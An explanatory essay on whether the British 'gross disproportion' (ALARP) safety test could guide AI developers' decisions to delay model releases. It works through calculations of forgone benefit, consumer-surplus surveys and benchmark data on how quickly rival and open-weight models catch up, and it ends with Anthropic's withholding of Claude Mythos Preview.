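# How much benefit is lost when one AI developer holds back a model

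## The gross disproportion test and whose losses count

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three publish safety frameworks that require stronger controls on a model's security and release once it crosses a set level of capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, admitting only vetted customers, or holding back its release.

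Suppose a developer has finished a model that writes good software and reads medical scans well, and its safety staff ask for six more months because the model is too helpful with dangerous biology. Colleagues object that the delay would deny the public half a year of a valuable product. They are counting the claimed benefit, which is how much the model would benefit people over those months if they had no other AI. But people will still have rival companies' models, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), tools built for a single job such as reading scans, and the developer's own previous model. The forgone benefit is what people would have had with the release minus what they have without it, and it may be a small part of the claimed benefit.

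Whether the gap between the two figures changes the decision depends on the rule for weighing a safeguard against the losses it causes. British safety law uses a demanding rule, the gross disproportion test, which some writers on AI safety now suggest adopting.

### The test

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in 1949. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in a trade magazine for safety professionals, describes it as a civil case about a breach of the Coal Mines Act 1911. Lord Justice Asquith interpreted "reasonably practicable" as narrower than "physically possible". Under his test, the mine owner weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate, because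 the risk is tiny by comparison.

The burden of proof therefore lies on the owner, or the "duty-holder" in later safety law. A developer in that position would have to show that a six-month delay would sacrifice far too much benefit, without its critics having to show that it would sacrifice little. The judgment, as quoted in conference slides by Bampton (2025), also requires the owner to make the calculation before the accident. An AI developer would have to forecast what other companies are about to offer when it makes its decision, so it could not justify an early release afterwards by pointing out that its rivals had turned out to be slow.

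A risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, when reducing it further would require a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, contrasts this test with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Ordinary analysis supports a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs, but ALARP requires it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, so a measure can be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is clearly grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

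Costs are weighed against safety benefits only within a band of risk. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), puts that band for members of the public between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year. Risks below the band are broadly acceptable and seldom call for more work. If a risk is above it, the operator must reduce it or stop, regardless of cost, unless there are exceptional reasons.

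Inside the band, everything turns on how much disproportion is "gross". In its principles for cost-benefit analysis HSE concedes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account, and that it has no formula of its own. It does have rules of thumb, which go back to its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They take the form of a disproportion factor, the number of times the sacrifice may exceed the value of the risk reduction before the duty-holder can refuse. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In symbols, the duty-holder may refuse a measure only if

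C > D × B

where C is the sacrifice, B the money value of the risk reduction and D the disproportion factor.

Other bodies use similar factors. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now-withdrawn HSE circular for inspectors of hazardous installations, put the factor at 10 or more for risks bordering on the intolerable. UKOPA recommends 10 unless an operator already has its own figure, and reports that Irish rules require at least 2, with a robust justification for anything under 10. For a model whose worst outcomes would kill many members of the public, 10 seems the natural starting point.

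HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) gives the example of a chemical plant where a process could explode, causing 20 deaths, 40 major injuries and 200 minor ones. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. HSE values a death at £1.25m, a major injury at £140,000 and a minor one at £11,000, which makes £32.8m for the whole accident. Multiplying this by the yearly chance and by 25 years gives £8,200 as the value of eliminating the risk. HSE applies a factor of 10 because the consequences are so severe, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend around £82,000.

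Some measures fail the test. In one of UKOPA's invented cases, an operator considers relaying 300 metres of rural pipeline in thicker steel for £1m. Given the small number of casualties this would avert over 40 years, the cost is about £62m for each death prevented, or 24.9 times the standard value of £2.5m, so the operator may refuse. Protective slabs over the same stretch have a ratio of 10.1, which UKOPA treats as borderline, and it tells the operator to recheck its assumptions before deciding. HSE's checklist includes a similar caution: if an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that is not compelling evidence against the measure. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are surely uncertain by more than a factor of three.

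### Whose losses go in the scale

The £82,000 in the chemical-plant example is the company's own money. HSE says "All claimed costs must be those incurred by the duty holder", which excludes costs to anyone else, including members of the public. But HSE counts every reduction in risk, whether to workers, the public or the wider community. This favours safety even before the disproportion factor is applied.

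That wording is from a July 2004 draft. HSE later included the checklist in its published guidance, as its index page *Expert guidance on risk management* shows. It has since moved its old guidelines to the National Archives. In June 2025, HSE said the ALARP guidelines for inspectors were under review but that it did not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk. It gave no new rule there on whose costs count.

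Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, has the same rule in a finished document, *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016). A train company weighing a safety measure may count the revenue it loses if trains run slower and any compensation it pays, but not the inconvenience to passengers or what they spend on other transport. Under the same rule, an AI developer weighing a six-month delay could count lost subscriptions and refunds to customers, but not the hours that users might have saved with the new model. On this narrow reading, the objection that the public would lose a valuable product fails, whatever substitutes the public has.

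On the narrow reading, good substitutes from rivals increase the developer's own sacrifice because customers leave, even though the public loses less. HSE limits what a company can claim for such losses. It counts only costs the company cannot recover, and it treats deferred production more strictly than lost production.

*Journey to ALARP*, a Ministry of Defence training presentation, says the cost of reducing a risk "includes the loss of defence capability" as well as money and other resources. If an armoured vehicle is safer with a lower top speed, the army may count the lost speed. This is a precedent for counting lost usefulness, but a weak one for counting other people's losses, because the ministry is both the duty-holder and the body that wants the capability, and the presentation limits the sacrifice to what the duty-holder incurs.

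Public losses might also enter as risk. In its withdrawn circular, HSE told inspectors that when a measure transfers risk to other people, the added risk reduces the measure's benefit, to the extent that the duty-holder controls that risk. A developer could argue that withholding a model that finds cancers early transfers risk to patients, but the argument is strained because the delay leaves patients facing a danger they already faced. In HSE's example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a bulk tank protects a site's neighbours but creates a danger for the workers who handle the drums.

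Lost user benefits therefore count in the test only if the sacrifice includes what society gives up. Asquith's words allow this wider reading, since he spoke of "the sacrifice involved in the measures" without saying whose, but both regulators have read him narrowly. AI developers already take the wider view. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments and that Anthropic weighs risks against benefits when it sets deployment standards. A public authority deciding whether to order a delay would probably also want to know what the public stood to lose.

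But anyone who takes the wider reading has to subtract the share of a model's benefit that people would get anyway, known as its replaceability. In a hypothetical case, a delay removes risk worth £100m and the factor is 10, so the developer must accept the delay unless the sacrifice exceeds £1bn. A claimed benefit of £3bn would exceed that threshold if the public lost all of it. If other models would supply 80 per cent of that benefit in the meantime, the public loses only £600m, and the developer must still accept the delay unless its own costs exceed £400m. A consistent wider reading would exclude revenue that moves to a competitor from those costs, because it is a loss to the developer but not to the public as a whole.

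### Why good practice comes first

The arithmetic has a limited role even in the industries that invented it. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that a risk is ALARP, or let a company use one to undermine existing standards and good practice. Good practice means the standards HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in a given kind of case. A company may depart from them only if it shows its alternative is at least as effective. It cannot argue that the standard is expensive, and by the same logic it could not argue that the standard deprives customers of something.

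The restriction has little to apply to in frontier AI yet. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that other safety-critical fields have established regulations and standards from which to derive safety requirements, and that frontier AI at present does not. Developers' own frameworks would not automatically fill the gap, since HSE does not accept that a high standard becomes compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. With a new technology, HSE expects the duty-holder to follow whatever good practice exists and then compare risk and sacrifice from first principles, with a presumption in favour of the further measure. Until standards exist, an AI developer has more scope to argue from lost benefits than a pipeline operator would. If a regulator recognised a minimum period of testing before release as good practice, for example, a developer could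 no longer use lost benefits to justify not following it.

### Proposals to apply the test to AI

Feakins and colleagues come closest to proposing the test for frontier models, in their work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite, so a release with even a negligible chance of causing one could never pass. They suggest using ALARP to solve this, so that a developer might go ahead if the sacrifice needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The suggestion is brief, and it does not solve the problem they raise. If the harm is infinite, so is the value of reducing its probability, and no finite sacrifice can be disproportionate to it. The test therefore needs either a finite estimate of harm or an openly qualitative judgement.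 They also do not propose a disproportion factor or settle whose losses count.

Ziosi and colleagues list ALARP among the established ways of deciding how much risk to accept, but observe that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds or marginal risk (the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline) instead. They are wary of cost-benefit analysis because they think it is poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, and handles public goods and hard-to-quantify harms badly. That criticism applies equally to forgone benefits. A third paper, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), applies the principle to complex models in engineering, including neural networks, but its definition requires risk reduction only until more of it becomes "disproportionate", rather than "grossly disproportionate". The difference matters because with a factor of 1 instead of 10, the £600m of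 forgone benefit in the example above would be enough to justify rejecting the delay.

The test is also disputed in the UK. Many who gave evidence to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) wanted the test's application re-evaluated, and in its interim report the taskforce blamed current interpretations of "reasonably practicable" for a culture of risk aversion that adds cost and time. In November 2025 the government published nine principles on applying ALARP and a related environmental standard, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's note *Unlocking the future* (2025).

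No known law imposes the gross disproportion test on the release of a frontier model. The minutes of a January 2026 board meeting at HSE (2026) confirm that employers must manage workplace risks, including those from using AI, but this duty falls on the firm that uses a model at work. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also protects people outside an employer's workforce, so a lawyer might argue that a developer based in Britain already owes the public a duty under it. No court is known to have considered this argument.

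## How to calculate the benefit actually lost

On the wider reading of the gross disproportion test, the sacrifice includes what the public loses while a developer holds a model back. Calculating that loss takes two forecasts of how much people will benefit from AI, one with the model released on time and one without it. The forgone benefit is the gap between them, summed over every month in which they differ:

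F = Σ [ V_released(t) − V_held(t) ]

Here F is the forgone benefit and V is the benefit people get in month t from everything available to them. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public proposals, has officials include "business as usual" among the shortlisted options they compare. The claimed benefit is calculated without that comparison, as if the second forecast were zero.

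The size of the gap in a given month depends on how much worse the best substitute is and how many users can move to it. The lag, meaning the time until another developer offers the same capability, determines how long the gap lasts. In a simple case with one rival, where users who cannot switch stay on the developer's older model, the average loss in a month is

(M − O) − s × (R − O)

M, O and R are the monthly benefits of the new model, the older model and the rival's model, each compared with having no AI, and s is the share of users who can switch. The first bracket is what everyone would lose if there were no rival. The second term subtracts the rival's improvement over the older model for the users who can switch. R rises as the rival catches up, but the formula caps it at M. If the rival's model becomes better than the delayed one, users who can switch would have chosen it anyway,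 so they lose nothing from the delay.

### A six-month delay, month by month

Suppose a developer delays a model by six months. The model would give its users 10 units of benefit a month, and the older model gives them 6. From month 2, a rival offers a model worth 8 units a month, which 80 per cent of the users can adopt. The other 20 per cent cannot switch, perhaps because they are under contract or have built software around the developer's models. From month 5, the rival's model is as good as the delayed one.

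| Month | Benefit with release | Without release, users who can switch (80%) | Without release, users who cannot (20%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Total | 60 | | | 12.8 |

In month 1, everyone uses the older model and loses 4 units. In each of the next three months, four-fifths of users lose 2 units and the rest lose 4, which averages 2.4 a month, or 7.2 over the three months. In the last two months, only the users who cannot switch lose anything. They lose 4 units a month, which averages 0.8 across all users, or 1.6 over the two months. The forgone benefit is 4 + 7.2 + 1.6 = 12.8 units.

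The claimed benefit is 60 units, but people would get 47.2 of them anyway, so the benefit actually lost is 12.8 units. The model's replaceability over the delay is therefore about 79 per cent. Comparing the new model with the older one alone gives a loss of 24 units, which is closer than 60 but still too high because it leaves out the rival.

Suppose the delay removes risk worth 2 units, and the disproportion factor is again 10. The developer may refuse the delay only if the sacrifice exceeds 20 units. It could refuse if the sacrifice were 60 or 24 units, but not if it were 12.8.

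This calculation ignores the safeguard's direct costs, such as the testers' pay and the computing they use. A real assessment would add these costs to the sacrifice, and in this example they could reach 7.2 units before the answer changed. The example also keeps the risk reduction fixed at 2, although a rival that replaces some of the model's benefit may also replace some of its risk.

The loss is 4 units in the first month of delay and 0.8 in the sixth. It shrinks as rivals catch up, so a developer that has already waited four months adds little to the total by waiting two more. By then the whole loss falls on the users who cannot switch. They are a fifth of the users but bear 4.8 of the 12.8 units lost over the six months.

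If a developer could vet those users and give them the model from the start, the forgone benefit would fall to 8, but the risk reduction would also be smaller. HSE expects industrial companies to look for similar arrangements. If lost production is a strong reason for refusing a measure, the company should show that phasing the work, or doing it during planned downtime, would not change the balance.

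### Changing the lag and the switching share

The lag and the switching share are forecasts, so either could be wrong. HSE says a company should vary its assumptions and check whether the answer changes, particularly if it is using the analysis to argue that a measure is not reasonably practicable. The table below does this for the example. In each row the rival's whole timetable moves, so "one month later" means the rival arrives in month 3 and matches the delayed model in month 6.

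| Rival's timetable | 80% can switch | 50% can switch | 20% can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month earlier | 9.6 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| As in the example | 12.8 | 17.0 | 21.2 |
| One month later | 16.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| Two months later | 19.2 | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| Three months later | 20.8 | 22.0 | 23.2 |

If 80 per cent of users can switch, the rival can be two months late and the developer must still accept the delay. If the rival keeps to the original timetable, the share of users who can switch can fall to about 29 per cent before the loss reaches 20. The two inputs are multiplied, so a fast rival does little to reduce the loss when few users can switch. If only 20 per cent can switch, even a rival with an equally good model on the first day would leave a loss of 19.2. Measuring the lag and the switching share therefore matters more to the result than the choice of formula.

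The older model's value can change too. The forum post *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Guthmann, 2026) lists ways people could get more out of existing AI models if developers stopped or slowed the training of new ones. Developers could still fine-tune existing models with little computing power and improve the software around them, and companies could reorganise their work to use them better. Suppose such work raised the older model's value from 6 to 7, starting in month 4, and would not have improved the new model as much. The loss measured against the older model alone would fall from 24 to 21. The full figure would fall only from 12.8 to 12.2, because most users would already have moved to the rival by then.

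HSE advises caution when inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, so a result of 24, only a fifth over the limit of 20, is weak grounds for refusing a safeguard. A developer that compares its model with no AI gets the claimed figure of 60 instead, which is wrong and, at three times the limit, also looks much more certain than it should.

The sum in the example stops at month 6, assuming that after the release people are as well off as if the model had never been late. Some losses could last longer. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Clancy imagines US income per person growing by 2.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent for one year, then returning to its usual rate. The extra growth is worth $90 a person, or $30.6bn across the country, in the first year. But Americans stay 0.1 per cent richer afterwards, and over 25 years the extra income totals $765bn. Adding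 a similar boost to life expectancy, which he values at $479bn, brings the total to about $1.2 trillion.

A delay that permanently slowed science would have the same kind of long tail, in the other direction. In the example, losing half a unit a month for two years after the release would add 12 units and bring the total to 24.8, enough for the developer to refuse. But Clancy values progress across a whole economy. When one developer waits, the loss lasts only until someone else, perhaps using a rival's model, makes the same discoveries. A developer that claims a longer loss would need to explain why nobody else would make them sooner.

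### Benefits that are only postponed

Some benefits are only delayed. HSE distinguishes lost production from deferred production, using the example of an oil or gas field. If safety work stops a platform for six months, the oil stays in the field and the company can sell it afterwards. The company may therefore count only "interest" on the late income, plus some operating costs during the work and at the end of the field's life, and not the full value of the oil. At 3.5 per cent a year, the rate HSE gives for discounting costs, selling £100m of oil six months late costs about £1.7m.

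The rule applies to plants whose lifespan depends on how long they operate. It mostly doesn't apply to frontier models, because a model is valuable while it is among the best available, and that period ends when better models appear, even if the developer released it late. A model due to be overtaken in December loses half its useful life if its release moves from January to July. Much of the developer's own loss is therefore never recovered.

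For users, whether the benefit is lost or only delayed depends on the task. A company that wants an old program translated into a modern programming language can have it done six months later, and loses only the benefit of having it sooner. A student with an exam in March can't prepare for it with a model released in July. If half of the 12.8 units came from work that could wait, the forgone benefit would be about 6.5 units, with 6.4 from the work that couldn't wait and 0.1 in interest on the rest.

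If a person dies during the delay, their benefit is lost rather than deferred, since someone who dies in month 3 gains nothing from a release in month 7. Bostrom (2026) bases his case for fairly short delays on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and that people will keep dying of ordinary causes for longer if superintelligence is launched later. He compares humanity to a heart patient who puts off a risky operation in the hope of a safer one and may die of the disease while waiting.

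Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive at all, so his daily figure doesn't measure the deaths caused by one company's delay. The loss from delaying a single model includes only the deaths that the model would have prevented and its substitutes would not. If the units in the example were lives saved each month, the delay would lead to 12.8 deaths instead of 60. At UKOPA's value of £2.5m for each death prevented, the loss would be £32m.

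It also matters which side of the test those lives are counted on. If they are part of the sacrifice, a factor of 10 could require a developer to accept a delay that leads to nine deaths for each life it saves. That seems hard to defend, because Asquith was weighing miners' safety against their employer's costs, and a bias towards safety makes less sense when there are lives on both sides.

The alternative is to treat the deaths as a transferred risk and subtract them from the safeguard's benefit before applying the factor. That argument is strained when applied to a delay, but its effect is large. If deaths made up 1 of the 12.8 units, moving that unit would reduce the value of the risk reduction from 2 to 1 and the limit from 20 to 10. The remaining sacrifice of 11.8 would exceed the limit, so the developer could refuse. The answer changes once deaths account for more than 0.8 units, so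 it could depend on a fairly small medical benefit that nobody else can supply.

### The public's loss and the developer's

In the same example, a good rival reduces the public's loss but increases the developer's. Suppose all the models sell at the same price and the developer makes a profit of 2 units a month from its whole customer base. With no rival, its customers would stay on the older model and lose 24 units, while the developer would lose nothing. With the rival, 80 per cent of them leave from month 2, so the developer loses 1.6 units a month for five months, or 8 in total. The customers' loss falls to 12.8 units.

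If the rival earns the same margin, it gains the 8 units that the developer loses. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, called this the "business-stealing effect". They studied markets where each new firm pays a fixed cost to set up, and where firms charge more than it costs them to supply one more unit. When a firm enters such a market and its competitors sell less as a result, its profit overstates what it adds to society. For a product that is the same whoever sells it, the true addition is

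the entrant's profit − (competitors' lost output × the gap between price and marginal cost)

Many more firms can enter a market than would be best for society. In one example, seven enter where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best.

Withholding a model reverses this process. The developer gives up profit, but its competitors sell more, so part of that profit is not a loss to society. Mankiw and Whinston also conclude that such markets attract too many firms. That conclusion does not apply to a finished model, because it depends on the set-up cost, which the developer has already paid by training the model. HM Treasury tells officials to leave such sunk costs out of an appraisal, and for the same reason a developer cannot include its training bill in the cost of a delay.

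Mankiw and Whinston also found an opposite effect. When products differ and people value variety, a new firm creates benefits for customers that it cannot collect as profit. A developer's lost profit can therefore understate the public's loss. In the example, the 12.8 units are benefits of this kind, which users would have enjoyed beyond what they paid.

A single score for each model also hides differences between users. A rival model worth 8 on average might be worth 10 to programmers and 4 to radiologists, who would then do better to stay with the older model. Applying the formula to each group of users separately would account for these differences.

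Economists have tried to separate the two effects in real markets. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* uses data from 135 US metropolitan areas to estimate how radio listening and revenue change with the number of stations. If a new station leaves total listening unchanged, its audience has come from other stations. The equivalent for AI would be to check whether people use AI less overall when one company's model is unavailable, or switch to other companies' models and use AI just as much.

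The Treasury's rules for official appraisals also separate the public's loss from any one organisation's. Officials must consider effects on the whole of UK society, and a transfer of money from one party to another does not in itself make society better or worse off. The Treasury defines a transfer as money paid with no good or service in return, so a subscription that moves to a rival does not qualify. But the profit on that subscription is like a transfer if the rival's costs are no higher and the profit stays within the society whose losses count. If a London developer's customers move to an American company, Britain loses the profit, and a British appraisal should include that loss.

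Mixing the two accounts can change the decision. Adding the developer's 8 units to the users' 12.8 gives 20.8, just over the limit, so the developer would appear free to refuse. That total is wrong because it includes the profit the developer loses but not the profit its rival gains.

On HSE's narrow reading, the sacrifice would be 8 units, and the developer would have to accept the delay. But if the developer made 6 units a month from its customers instead of 2, its lost profit would be 24. It could then refuse the delay even though the public would lose only 12.8, and only because its customers could switch to good alternatives. The narrow reading therefore gives a company with strong competitors more grounds to refuse a safeguard than a monopolist would have.

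### What existing valuations measure

A developer who needs a money value for the formula can find some large published estimates. The best known come from surveys that ask people how much money they would accept to go without AI. A *Wall Street Journal* article by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the benefit to Americans in 2024 at $97bn beyond what they paid, compared with about $7bn in US revenue for four leading suppliers.

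In a later, fuller study, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked US users whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and the researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate a demand curve. From 1,908 usable responses in March 2026, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to give up the tools for a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172bn a year.

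The $172bn is a claimed benefit for the whole industry, so half of it, $86bn, is not a sound starting point for pricing one developer's six-month delay. Crediting each developer with a share based on how many respondents used its product would count some of the benefit more than once. In the survey, 81 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT, 55 per cent Gemini, 19 per cent Claude and 16 per cent Grok. On that basis OpenAI could claim $70bn, and the four developers' claims would add up to about 1.7 times the total. The survey question also removes every tool at once, so the answers don't show what people would do if only one were missing. And it takes away the tools people already have, whereas a delayed release leaves the older model in place.

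Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in valuations between users of different tools. Using several tools also made no significant difference, which they say possibly hints that the average user finds it easy to substitute one tool for another. This is weak evidence, because failing to find a difference is not the same as measuring how much people would lose by switching.

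The value of AI is spread unevenly among users. The median user would have given up AI for a month for about $11, less than a tenth of the average, and 12 per cent of respondents turned down even $500. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the same measure, attributes the gap between the median and the average to a small number of users who get much more value than most. The switching share in the formula should therefore be weighted by value instead of by headcount. If the 20 per cent of users who could not switch accounted for half the benefit, the forgone benefit in the example would be 17 units instead of 12.8.

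The change in average valuation between surveys is closer to the value of a new model. It rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. If better models caused the whole increase, eight months of progress by every developer was worth $26.50 a month to the average user. For 115 million users over six months, that is about $18bn, roughly a fifth of the $86bn. The loss from one developer's delay would probably be smaller, because the others would keep improving their models. The estimate is crude, because people may also have become more practised with the tools, and the type of person who uses them may have changed.

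The surveys also leave out the profits of businesses that use AI and wider effects such as faster scientific discovery. They may understate the yearly benefit to consumers too, because people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to go without AI for a year. A developer could fairly say that consumers' answers understate its model's value in a laboratory, but it would still have to subtract the value other models could provide there.

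Estimates of what a general pause would cost are no easier to convert into the benefit lost when one developer holds back a model. Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) models a two-year international pause beginning in 2028 and predicts that the S&P 500 index of large US companies would immediately fall by 27.8 per cent, and the value of frontier AI developers by 69 per cent. These are shareholders' losses, and the model assumes that the pause slows AI progress everywhere, so customers cannot switch to a rival that is advancing faster.

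Dividing the loss by 24 would not give a valid monthly loss either. In the same model, a one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5 per cent and a four-year pause by 29.6 per cent, presumably because much of the loss comes from the assumption that regulation will keep slowing progress after the pause.

In September 2026 Guthmann wrote that he had not seen great analysis of how much benefit is lost per unit of time during a pause. The loss from one developer's delay should be easier to estimate, because most of the industry carries on and researchers can measure its products. They could survey users, asking how much money they would accept to wait six months for a particular new model while keeping their current one and access to every rival's.

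## How soon other developers match a withheld model

In the worked example, a rival offered a partial substitute after one month and an equal one after four. Those numbers were invented, but researchers have measured real lags. They mostly compare models' scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). In 2026, leading developers were typically one to three months apart on general ability, and open-weight models trailed by roughly three to seven months. A model that is unusually far ahead at one kind of work can stay unmatched for longer.

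### How the two main indexes work

A single benchmark is useful only until models score close to the maximum. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places every model on one scale. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

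score = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, which lets it compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

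The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gap equals a little under a month of progress.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, scores them with a weighted average of nine tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. The score is easier to interpret than Epoch's, but the company changes the tests between versions, so a score from April 2026 can't be reliably compared with one from November.

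### Lags between leading developers

In late April 2026, models from four American companies had similar scores on Epoch AI's scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. At a rate of 14 points a year, Google was 1.4 months behind OpenAI, Anthropic 1.7 and Meta 2.7. These gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, since the plausible range for GPT-5.5 runs from 155.4 to 165.8. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) also ranks GPT-5.5 first, at 60 on a different scale, with the Google and Anthropic models both at 57.

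Developers also lose the lead quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October 2026, while only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) found slightly better than Carbon, but Neon ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A six-month delay would therefore outlast the lead that a new model usually has. However, these figures cover only models with enough published results, and Epoch points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that outside testers could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 when Anthropic kept it from the public in June 2026. A developer is most likely to hold back a model that is unusually far ahead, so others could take longer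 to match it than the normal lag between public releases suggests.

### Lags for open-weight models

Open-weight models matter as substitutes because no company can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025.

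The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag would be six months.

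Whether Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, depends on the rule used. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. It has not caught up under the stricter rule, but it could have under the generous one, because both scores are uncertain.

Epoch also measured the gap in points. The average was 8 points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11), which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The stricter figures are better for calculating forgone benefit, because users who lose access to a model need a substitute that is as good, not just one that might be.

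When Epoch launched the index, a model that scored 5 points higher could complete software tasks roughly twice as long, as measured by the research non-profit METR. If that relationship still holds, the 8-point gap means that the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones can.

Other estimates range from about three to seven months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to find the first closed model that had reached the level of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed the same model with its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did too, but only on computer security, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds results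 from the autumn, and the news site The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research.

| Estimate by | Test | Open-weight lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Short security tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
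| Lyptus Research | Offensive security tasks | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Security index, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 |

Four of these rows are for one model, GLM-5.2, whose lag is twice as long on one test as on another. It does worst on AISI's long simulated attacks, though AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because AISI has only a few such simulations.

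The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, finds that open models take half as long to match the first closed model of each generation as they did in the generation before. But Epoch's general figure for the lag has grown by a month, and it may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers cannot practise for.

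Open models are often cheaper, which makes up for some of the wait. AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2 on security tasks that both solved every time. A user with thousands of routine tasks might prefer the later, cheaper model.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave the model to more than 40 organisations to scan their own code and widely used open-source programs. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the eleven in the main programme, Project Glasswing. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities, expected other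 companies to release models with similar abilities in 6 to 18 months.

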